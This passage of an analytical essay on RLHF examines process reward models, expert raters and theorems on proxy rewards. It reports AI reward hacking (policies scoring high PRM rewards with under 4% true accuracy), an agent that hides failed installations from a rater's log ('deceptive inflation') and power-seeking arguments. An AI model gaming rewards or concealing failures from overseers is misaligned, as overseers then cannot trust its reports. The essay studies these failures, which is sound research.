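| Pipeline | Yes, if a reward model learns the verdicts | Tractable where people can check a flaw once they see it, undecided elsewhere | Fundamental on present evidence |
| Overseer | Yes | As above, and an AI judge might extend the range | Fundamental on present evidence, since AI judges can be misled too |

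Feedback from a human judge assisted by a critic counts as RLHF under both the pipeline and overseer definitions, but which experiments count as tests of it depends on the definition. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues had no human judge, so it is a direct test of RLHF only under the overseer definition. Under the pipeline definition, a direct test would have to compare a model trained on the verdicts of people who saw a debate with one trained on the verdicts of people who saw only the answers.

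## When human feedback covers each step or comes from experts

A developer who distrusts raters' verdicts can keep human raters but change what they judge, or hire better raters. In process supervision, raters judge every step of a solution instead of only its result. In expert rating, specialists answer the usual questions and get time to think. Neither change requires AI help, so both look like ordinary RLHF under any of the definitions. In practice, developers soon passed much of this judging to machines, and whether the result counts as RLHF then depends on the definition.

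### Scoring a solution step by step

Take an invented word problem. Tickets cost £12, children pay half price, and every booking carries a £6 fee. What do two adults and three children pay? A model answers:

1. Two adult tickets cost 2 × 12 = 24.
2. A child's ticket costs 12 ÷ 2 = 6.
3. Three children's tickets cost 3 × 6 = 16.
4. Together the tickets cost 24 + 16 = 40.
5. With the fee, the total is 40 + 6 = 46.

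The right total is £48. Outcome supervision marks the whole solution wrong, without showing that four of the five sums were correct. A rater who judges the process has to read the working, but can identify step 3 as the first error. The first error can be at any of the five steps or nowhere, so there are six possible verdicts, and a verdict can carry up to $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of information instead of one.

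A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict such verdicts. Given a problem $x$ and steps $s_1,\dots,s_n$, it estimates for each step

$$p_i = P(s_i \text{ is correct} \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_i)$$

and the developer combines the estimates into one score. Suppose they are 0.99, 0.98, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.97. Their product, roughly the chance that every step is right, is 0.04, and the lowest of them is 0.05. Their average, the rule in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025), is 0.79. By that rule this solution would beat a correct one whose steps all scored 0.75.

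The estimates for steps 4 and 5 depend on what "correct" means. The sum 24 + 16 = 40 is right, but the 16 should not be there. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) stated that nobody had formally defined a correct step, and proposed counting every step after a wrong one as wrong. Other researchers count a later step as correct if it is valid in itself.

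### Two experiments with human step labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. Raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. After cleaning, the data covered 1,560 solutions and 9,856 steps.

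The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often at least one step was wrong. In one example, the model had to calculate how many face masks a person uses in two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice per outing. It correctly answered 12, but one of its steps claimed that "there are 2 days in a day".

| Training, and how the developer chose among 96 samples | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
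|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| The same plus reinforcement learning, outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| The same plus reinforcement learning, process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

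Rewarding only the final answer left many more bad steps than imitating human solutions did. But a reward model trained on human step labels did hardly better than one trained only on final answers, and the small differences between the last four rows are within the noise. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

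Lightman and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, used harder competition-style problems and 800,000 human step labels, about eighty times as many as before. To save effort, they favoured convincing wrong solutions when choosing what to send to raters. This time process supervision clearly did better, and the process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a summary for the public, said it was unknown how broadly the results would generalise beyond mathematics.

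"Solved" here means that a generator wrote many solutions to each problem and the reward model picked a correct one. Lightman and colleagues did not train the generator by reinforcement learning, so they tested filtering. The pipeline definition requires a policy that someone optimises against the reward model, so it excludes this experiment, even though the experiment used one of the largest collections of human feedback on reasoning. The overseer definition also excludes it, because nobody fine-tuned the generator on the evaluations.

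The method in the last row of the DeepMind table counts as RLHF, at least under the short version of the pipeline definition. The model proposed 96 candidates for each step, the process reward model chose the best, and the model then learned to imitate the finished solutions. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* runs PPO with a reward after every step. Whether training with the same human labels counts as RLHF therefore depends on what the developer does with the reward model, but any mistakes in the labels carry over in both cases.

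### Step labels without raters

Few groups could afford to repeat this. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) calls the cost of annotation the bottleneck, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists sampled continuations and AI judges as substitutes for human labels.

The method called Math-Shepherd uses continuations. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and a program checks the answers against the known one. If $N$ continuations end in answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and the right answer is $a^*$, the estimate for step $i$ is

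$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. In the ticket problem, perhaps seven of eight continuations from step 2 reach £48, but only one of eight from step 3, because one of them notices the slip and corrects it. The proportion, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as the usual measure, gives step 3 a score of 0.125. A looser rule that asks only whether some continuation succeeds would pass it.

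This takes a lot of computing, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) looks for the first error by repeated halving. It aims to cut a solution into 16 pieces, which takes about four rounds. The cuts can fall anywhere, even mid-sentence. Such pieces would have been odd to give human raters, but the hypothesis is that a PRM does not need steps that make sense to a reader.

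These labels are attached to steps but based on outcomes, since a step counts as good if it tends to lead to the right answer. Humans contribute only an answer key, as with verifiable rewards, and the pipeline definition excludes both for that reason. Some of the original purpose is also lost, because a step that is wrong but harmless to the final answer, like the two days in a day, can be labeled good.

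AI judges can at least read the step itself. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* cites work in which judges' labels made better training data than continuations did, although a year earlier *MM-PRM* had called a search-based version of continuations the most effective approach. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) derives labels without judges, using puzzles in a formal planning language that specifies when each action is allowed. In a sample of 100 cases, PRMs trained on these labels were better at finding the first wrong step, even in reasoning written in ordinary language.

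### Where process reward models stand

The best-known verdict on PRMs is negative. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, on rewards from fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, whether for outcomes or steps, because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large training runs and because retraining them took substantial resources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, adds that the team had tried PRMs early on and given them up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right.

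Later work gives some support to this. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found that policies trained only on PRM scores reached rewards above 0.9 while their true accuracy stayed below 4%. The policy was small and the problems were hard, so low accuracy alone would prove little, but the reward should not have risen unless accuracy did too. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. This is partly because most steps in their training data are correct.

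Using a PRM only to guide a search avoids training a model against it, but the PRM's mistakes still affect the search. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), PRM-guided search beat repeated sampling when there were few samples but fell behind as the number grew. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that PRMs usually fail to generalise to problems harder than those in the standard datasets, and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to critique each step.

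Researchers are still developing PRMs. Some now have the PRM write out its reasons before it labels a step. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether PRMs can find errors in medical reasoning, and *PRO-Step* (2026) trains one to check whether a step is logical and whether retrieved documents support it. According to *PRO-Step*, however, most PRM research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct. Three years after OpenAI's summary, it is still only partly known how well process supervision works outside mathematics.

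Researchers also disagree about whether models should reason in human-style steps. Uesato and colleagues count it as a strength that process feedback selects for reasoning people understand. The DeepSeek team suspected that human reasoning patterns limit a model, so they let R1-Zero find its own. It did well on the benchmarks, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. A later reward for sticking to one language made the text more readable but performance slightly worse. The loss may be larger for a model whose best methods are less like ours.

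### Steps that no rater can judge

Process supervision addresses feedback that is sparse, with only one signal after a long solution, and coarse, with no indication of where the solution went wrong. Casper and colleagues treat sparse rewards as part of the difficulty of optimising policies, which they call tractable. The trade-off between rich and efficient feedback remains, because developers get more information per solution but need more labelling, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also names as a drawback of process reward models.

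Step labels help a great deal when raters overlook errors they could recognize. For example, a rater might miss an error 60% of the time when skimming a thirty-step solution, but only 10% of the time when checking each step separately. Splitting the solution doesn't help if the error is in a single claim that the rater can't assess. The DeepMind raters checked primary-school arithmetic with a reference solution in front of them, so we can't infer much from their success about such claims.

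Step feedback can be harder for people to give than outcome feedback. In Uesato and colleagues' example of computer chip layout, a developer can measure a finished chip's area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. They conclude that step feedback will stay competitive only if human understanding improves, and suggest training raters, working with experts, or using AI help such as debate.

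They also argue on theoretical grounds that feedback on each step could make an assistant less likely to manipulate people. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction may learn to nudge them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when it happens, a later shift in their tastes does not raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favour the nudge. This seems right, but it protects people only from slow manipulation, not from a single persuasive step. The researchers had not tested the argument, and they could not have tested it on arithmetic problems.

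### What specialists can fix

Expert raters bring knowledge, spend more time on each answer, and often use tools such as a search engine or a reference library. Hiring them involves three problems that Casper and colleagues classify. They consider selecting good raters tractable, but they consider people's difficulty with hard tasks and the trade-off between cost and quality fundamental.

Hiring specialists is a way of selecting raters, but it can also remove what looks like a limit on human judgement. In the earlier example, raters overlooked B's merits 95% of the time, and both comparisons and numerical ratings favoured the worse answer. If B is a treatment plan and physicians miss its merits only 20% of the time, comparisons favour B by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$. The defect then came from the developer's choice of raters, and it was tractable even under the unaided-rater definition, because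 the physicians had no help from AI.

Giving raters more knowledge and time helps only up to a point. The raters who missed over half of the critical errors in summaries had no time limit. Even the experienced programmers in the CriticGPT experiment caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic model did. When work goes beyond what any specialist understands, hiring more knowledgeable raters isn't possible.

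Between those extremes are many answers that specialists could judge if they did enough work. Casper and colleagues briefly note that extensive research by the evaluator may be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. For these answers, the limit on evaluation is a limit on spending. Using experts therefore replaces one limitation on the fundamental list, the difficulty of evaluation, with another, the cost of feedback. This is some progress, because budgets can grow faster than human intelligence.

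The arithmetic of that spending is less favourable to experts than one might expect. Suppose raters pick the better of two answers with probability $p$ and err independently. For the majority to stand two standard errors clear of an even split, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{4p(1-p)}{(p - \tfrac12)^2}$$

judgements. With invented prices of $100 for a specialist's verdict and $1 for anyone else's, this gives:

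| Rater | Picks the better answer | Judgements needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 80% | about 7 | $700 |
| Ordinary | 55% | about 400 | $400 |
| Ordinary | 52% | about 2,500 | $2,500 |
| Ordinary | 45% | no number is enough | none is enough |

Ordinary raters who are right slightly more often than wrong can still be better value than experts, because a reward model averages out their mistakes. Experts become worth the cost when ordinary raters' accuracy is close to chance, and necessary when those raters are wrong more often than right. Without a few expert judgments for comparison, a developer may not know which of these cases applies.

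### Fewer labels, more thought

In the 2022 post on the different senses of RLHF, Buck Shlegeris argued that if training needed far fewer labels, specialists could provide all of them. He wrote that developers would be in a much better position if they needed only thousands of labels and critiques from a "crack team" of the best labellers, rather than millions. But he thought such efficiency would matter mainly once somebody had solutions to the oversight and catastrophe problems, and he normally advised against working on efficiency.

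JanB, a commenter, found this puzzling. Shlegeris was keen on recursive oversight schemes, and JanB replied that needing fewer labels would let developers use human experts "with plenty of deliberation time". JanB expected this to work at least as well as several rounds of debate, or of recursive reward modelling, with lay people judging under time pressure. On that view, work on efficiency also addresses the oversight problems. JanB added that oversight schemes make models more capable too, so the worry about bringing powerful AI sooner is not obviously a reason to prefer them.

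JanB offered no evidence for the comparison, and it changes several things at once, since one side has expertise and time while the other has only AI help. A developer who could afford the experts could also show them the debate. Still, the comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who tests an oversight scheme only on hurried lay judges, because better working conditions might provide some of the benefit. The code-review result counts somewhat against JanB, though fifty minutes is not much time to deliberate, and finding planted bugs is a task unusually well suited to a machine.

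### A marking scheme for proofs

Developers can also get more from experts' time with a rubric, a written marking scheme that an AI grader can apply to any number of answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a rubric to train a model to write mathematical proofs. They wanted an alternative to rewarding final answers, because a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning and many proofs have no final answer to check.

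The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of these, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The researchers trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score. If the expert gave $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, the verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.

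The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing faults. So the experts also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model on those grades to check whether the faults were real. When they added this model's assessment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

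Finally, they trained a proof writer with the verifier as its reward model. The writer had to assess its own proof as well. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of the self-assessment. A writer that produces a worthless proof and accurately says so earns up to 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing.

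Experts who marked the finished model's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, compared with a best human score of 90. The model produced these proofs with a very large search, starting from 64 candidates per problem and up to 64 checks of each, so training alone does not explain the results. Shao and colleagues also did not compare expert scores with scores from less qualified raters. The study does show that a fairly coarse rubric, with three possible marks, can support training on work that no program checks.

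Besides the rubric, the method relied on experts to score actual proofs and criticisms, which is human feedback in the ordinary sense. If the experts had only written the rubric and left an untrained AI grader to apply it, the method would have been closer to Constitutional AI, with the same doubts about the grader's biases.

### A difference in kind or in degree

Another comment under Shlegeris's post suggests a way to compare experts with assisted raters. davidad distinguished the reward model's score, the rater's click, and what "a whole human research group" would conclude about the answer with unlimited time and assistance. Writing $\hat r$, $h$ and $d$ for these, on a common scale,

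$$|\hat r - d| \le |\hat r - h| + |h - d|$$

More data and better reward models shrink the gap between $\hat r$ and $h$. Shlegeris had cited an experiment by Gao and colleagues. As davidad read it, the experiment was about this gap, but he was worried about the gap between $h$ and $d$.

Using a specialist with a free week and using a lay person with a good critic are both ways to bring $h$ closer to $d$. By this measure, they differ only in degree, and either might do better on a given task. The ideal davidad describes also includes assistance. If people ultimately care about the verdict a group would reach with all the help it could get, it seems arbitrary to say that a rater who gets some of that help is no longer giving human feedback.

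As models improve, AI assistants can improve with them, while next year's physicians will know roughly what this year's do. Better raters therefore improve feedback by a fixed amount, and continued improvement would require help that keeps getting better. However, specialists did not learn from the same data as the policy, so they are less likely than a related model to share its blind spots.

The proof-marking project moved gradually from expert scores to automatic labels. Experts began by scoring the proofs themselves. As the proofs got harder and the errors subtler, the researchers showed them the verifier's criticisms to speed up the work. Checking a reported fault was easier than finding one, and models could learn to do the checking too, so the researchers used automatic labels instead of experts in the last two rounds of training. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert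 judgement. Under the unaided-rater definition, the project stopped being RLHF when the experts first saw the criticisms. Under the pipeline definition, it stopped when automatic labels replaced the experts, or a little later if one counts what the verifier had already learned from people. Under the overseer definition, it was RLHF throughout.

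## Which limitations remain under every definition

In the proof-marking project, replacing the experts' labels with automatic ones changed whether the training counted as RLHF, but some limitations remained because they don't depend on who judges. Theorems are a good place to look for such limitations because they state their assumptions explicitly, so a reader can check whether any of them concern people. Casper and colleagues cite two theorems to support their claim that optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking, and neither theorem involves a rater.

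### Two rewards that never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can safely optimise a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call the two rewards hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

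where $J$ is a policy's average total reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is really worth 1, but the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is unhackable. Each extra proxy point means another clean room, and the robot can give up at most the kitchen in exchange, so the true total never falls. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot can gain a point by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms.

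The better proxy also fails once the robot can act at random (an extension of their example). A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of rewards is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates all the policies the same. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and two non-constant linear functions that never change in opposite directions must rank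 policies identically. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered.

When the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that result. It also extends the impossibility result to learned models of an environment, where it finds no such exception for finite sets of policies.

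The proof doesn't involve humans, so the theorem applies whether the proxy comes from contractors, an AI judge or a program that runs tests. It therefore covers all three definitions of RLHF, and other methods too. But calling a proxy hackable means only that training could exploit it, not that it will. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but happen to be excellent, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

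*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a weaker definition, under which hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true reward than a reference policy, such as the model before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxies avoid hacking in this sense. So Casper and colleagues' claim that an imperfect reward model always leaves hacking possible holds under the strict definition but can fail under the weaker one.

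*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It concerns policies that differ only in how strongly they optimise the proxy, and it assumes little about the true reward except that it is bounded. As optimisation gets stronger, the true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. Because the true reward can rise throughout, "inevitability" overstates the result.

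### Leaving out part of what matters

The other theorem Casper and colleagues cite comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). A person values several attributes of the world but gives a robot a fixed proxy that includes only some of them. The theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, so gains in one attribute eventually require too large a loss in another. It also assumes that at least one of the omitted attributes can fall very low. Under these assumptions, a robot that keeps optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, by an arbitrarily large amount.

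As a mild example of the mechanism, suppose a school's value is the sum of its results in maths, reading, music and sport, and limited staff time caps the sum of their squares at 100. (The formulas are from the paper, but the school is invented.) The school starts with 3 in maths, 3 in reading and 6 in each of the others, totalling 18. If the head is told to maximise maths and reading, those two rise to about 7.1 each, music and sport fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14.1.

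In this proof, the human only holds the values and provides the proxy. Nobody rates anything, and the proof would also hold for a reward written by hand.

Unlike Skalse and colleagues' result, this one can be avoided in a way that looks rather like RLHF. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. Every short period of optimisation is then an improvement, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. If the robot may waste resources, the safest course is to switch it off at once. A developer who collects fresh comparisons every week, as Bai and colleagues did in 2022, is closer to this arrangement than to the fixed proxy in the theorem. But the person still has to notice that music has become the urgent problem, which an unaided rater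 may be unable to do.

### Combining preferences that conflict

Results about conflicting preferences do involve people, because a conflict requires at least two. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three out of five people rank three colours in the order blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Under the Borda count described earlier, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so standard RLHF favours red, although most of the group likes blue best.

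This particular defect can be addressed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy reweighted the Bradley-Terry loss so that the reward model follows the majority's ranking whenever the majority has a consistent one.

Sometimes it has none. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No reward function can match these majorities, because it would need

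$$r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$$

The same 2026 paper cites a proof that the chance of such a cycle approaches certainty as the pool of raters grows. That result must depend on how opinions vary and how many answers there are. Raters who all share one ranking never produce a cycle, and if a very large group ranks three options at random, the chance is only about 9%. Developers can also do without a single score for each answer. Nash learning from human feedback, which *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) discusses alongside RLHF, uses predictions of which of two answers people would prefer, and those predictions can form a cycle.

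A harder limit concerns honesty. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers algorithms under which no rater can gain by misreporting a preference. With $k$ raters, the policy that any such algorithm produces falls short of the best one, in the worst case, by at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

For one rater the bound is zero, and for ten it is 0.9. The proof shows that an algorithm that did better than this bound would yield a voting rule with no dictator, at least three possible winners and no way for voters to gain by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections, shows that no such rule exists.

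This bound is a worst case, and it matters only if raters would lie to steer the model. Contractors who are paid by the label may have no reason to lie. The raters in the proof don't have to be human, and ten AI judges with conflicting aims would also fit. With a single AI judge and a single constitution, $k$ is 1 and the bound disappears. But somebody still has to decide what goes into the constitution, and if several people vote on that, the theorem about elections applies to them.

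### Raters who see part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) contains the result with the most realistic model of a rater. In its model, the policy sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only a record such as a log file, forms beliefs about what happened, and judges by the expected value given those beliefs. The other assumptions are generous, with unlimited comparisons and a rater whose random errors follow the usual formula exactly.

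In an example with invented numbers, an agent can install an extra piece of software, and the installation works half the time. Success is worth 5 and leaves a message in the log, while failure damages the system and is worth −7. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves the log empty, just as if the agent had never tried. The rater thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, so they value it at −0.7.

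| What the agent does | Average value to the rater | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | −0.7 | 0 |
| Tries it and logs any error | −1 | −1 |
| Tries it and hides any error | 2.15 | −1 |

Skipping is the best choice, but RLHF trains the agent to try the installation and hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy makes the rater overestimate it. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the policy accepts a worse actual result so that the rater won't underestimate it. In one of their experiments, a simulated rater strongly suspected that empty logs concealed failures. The agent then openly attempted a risky installation it should have skipped, because skipping would also have left an empty log.

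The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Under that assumption, if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

This proof represents the human as a table of probabilities that lists what the rater believes after each possible record. An AI judge that reads the same records can be represented the same way. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation. Scott Emmons, a co-author, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that he expects the same trade-off in any process that maximises how good a person believes the world to be. He thought the existing proof might already cover this, but wanted to check the mathematics.

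The theorem assumes that the rater hasn't been shown everything, so it doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues' verdict that partial observation is tractable. Where full access is impossible, a developer who knew the rater's beliefs could account for them. Doing so led to the best policy in three of Lang and colleagues' four small tests. But it can't work if hiding a failure and doing nothing leave identical records, because no feedback based on those records can reveal which one the rater would consider worse.

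Emmons also suggested reading the model more broadly. A chess program that searches further ahead than its opponent in effect sees facts that the opponent can't, though both look at the same board. If limited reasoning works like limited observation, giving raters the complete log won't be enough, and the tractable problem of partial observation becomes part of the fundamental problem of judging difficult work. The paper doesn't prove anything about this reading.

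### Measuring over-optimisation

Theorems about proxies don't establish how soon problems start. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

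It rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score from picking the best of $n$ answers followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in the bracket. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ (invented values), the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. By $d = 4$ the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall. The usual penalty for drift did not improve the gold score available at a given distance and worked much like stopping early, though the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

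No person judged the trained policies, so these curves measure how far a small network departs from a large one. If the gold model had learned its raters' mistakes, a policy that exploited those mistakes would have counted as a success.

Later work shows that the effect doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods in the direct preference optimisation family, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The curve fitted well, which somewhat surprised the researchers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how much is lost by aligning to a proxy when training reaches its exact optimum. Its derivation, which also involves no rater, shows that the proxy's influence grows exponentially as the drift penalty weakens.

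Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the quantity that Gao and colleagues could not describe neatly, the number of comparisons. In their model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, then, allowing more drift without more data gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. With $p = 1$ and plenty of room to drift, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling from about 4.5 to 5.4 standard deviations. By the prices quoted earlier, that hundredfold increase is roughly what a developer could afford by switching from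 human labels to AI ones.

The bound holds for both perfect and noisy labels, whoever supplies them. It assumes that the values of different answers are unrelated, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas reward models are useful because they can generalise. Still, in experiments with real networks, where a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve with the formula's shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

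### The ten limitations sorted again

Based on these results, the table below classifies the ten limitations that Casper and colleagues call fundamental under each definition. A limitation is "fixable" if some method within the definition reduces the problem to a level a developer could accept. It is "fundamental" if no method within the definition does so but some method outside it might. It is "not peculiar" if the problem persists and also occurs in training on other kinds of reward, so changing the source of the feedback won't help.

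| Limitation | Unaided-rater definition | Pipeline definition | Overseer definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Fixable on some tasks | Fixable on some tasks | An AI critic can point out flaws that people are able to check, but unaided raters have no critic |
| People can be misled | Fundamental | Fundamental | Fundamental | Critics can mislead raters and policies can fool AI judges, whereas nobody can persuade a program that checks answers |
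| Quality trades off against cost | Fundamental | Fundamental | Fixable | AI labels cost about a hundredth as much, and only the overseer definition lets them replace human ones |
| Richness trades off against efficiency | Fixable in part | Fixable in part | Fixable | Asking people how much they prefer an answer takes little extra time, but labelling every step takes a lot unless an AI does it |
| A reward function struggles to represent one person's values | Fixable in part | Fundamental | Fixable in part | Only the pipeline definition insists on a score for each output, though missing context is a problem for any method |
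| A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Not peculiar | Not peculiar | Not peculiar | Groups that disagree cannot all get what they want from one system, however developers train it |
| The reward model can generalise badly | Fixable at a high price | Fundamental | Fixable at a high price | People could score every practice answer themselves, which would leave no reward model to go wrong |
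| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Not peculiar | Not peculiar | Not peculiar | A hand-written reward or a program's check can also differ from the real goal |
| The policy can fail in use despite correct rewards | Not peculiar | Not peculiar | Not peculiar | Any policy learns from a finite set of situations and then meets others |
| Optimal agents tend to seek power | Not peculiar | Not peculiar | Not peculiar | The argument is about optimal policies and most rewards, wherever the rewards come from |

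Five of the ten limitations have the same entry in every column. Some entries are judgement calls, especially the one for misleading people, which a better scheme could change.

Of the four limitations on feedback, misleading the rater remains under every definition, because every method in all three classes trains a policy to satisfy a judge, and every kind of judge so far has proved fallible. Difficult tasks and cost are among the limitations that depend most on the definition, because the definitions disagree mainly about who gives the feedback. Richness depends on it less, because unaided raters can already supply some richer feedback cheaply.

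Among the limitations of reward models, bad generalisation depends on having a learned proxy, so it disappears if people score everything themselves. Reward hacking can still occur, because Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires only two different rewards, neither of which has to be learned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise treats human annotations, AI labels and programmatic verifiers as three ways of building a proxy, each of which can differ from what developers want.

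Power-seeking and bad generalisation by the policy are limitations of any training on reward. Bad generalisation also affects models that only imitate examples, since they can fail in situations the examples didn't cover. Power-seeking appears in every column, but the case for it is less secure than this suggests. Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most rewards, but trained models are not optimal. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously shown that power-seeking makes slight errors in a reward catastrophic.

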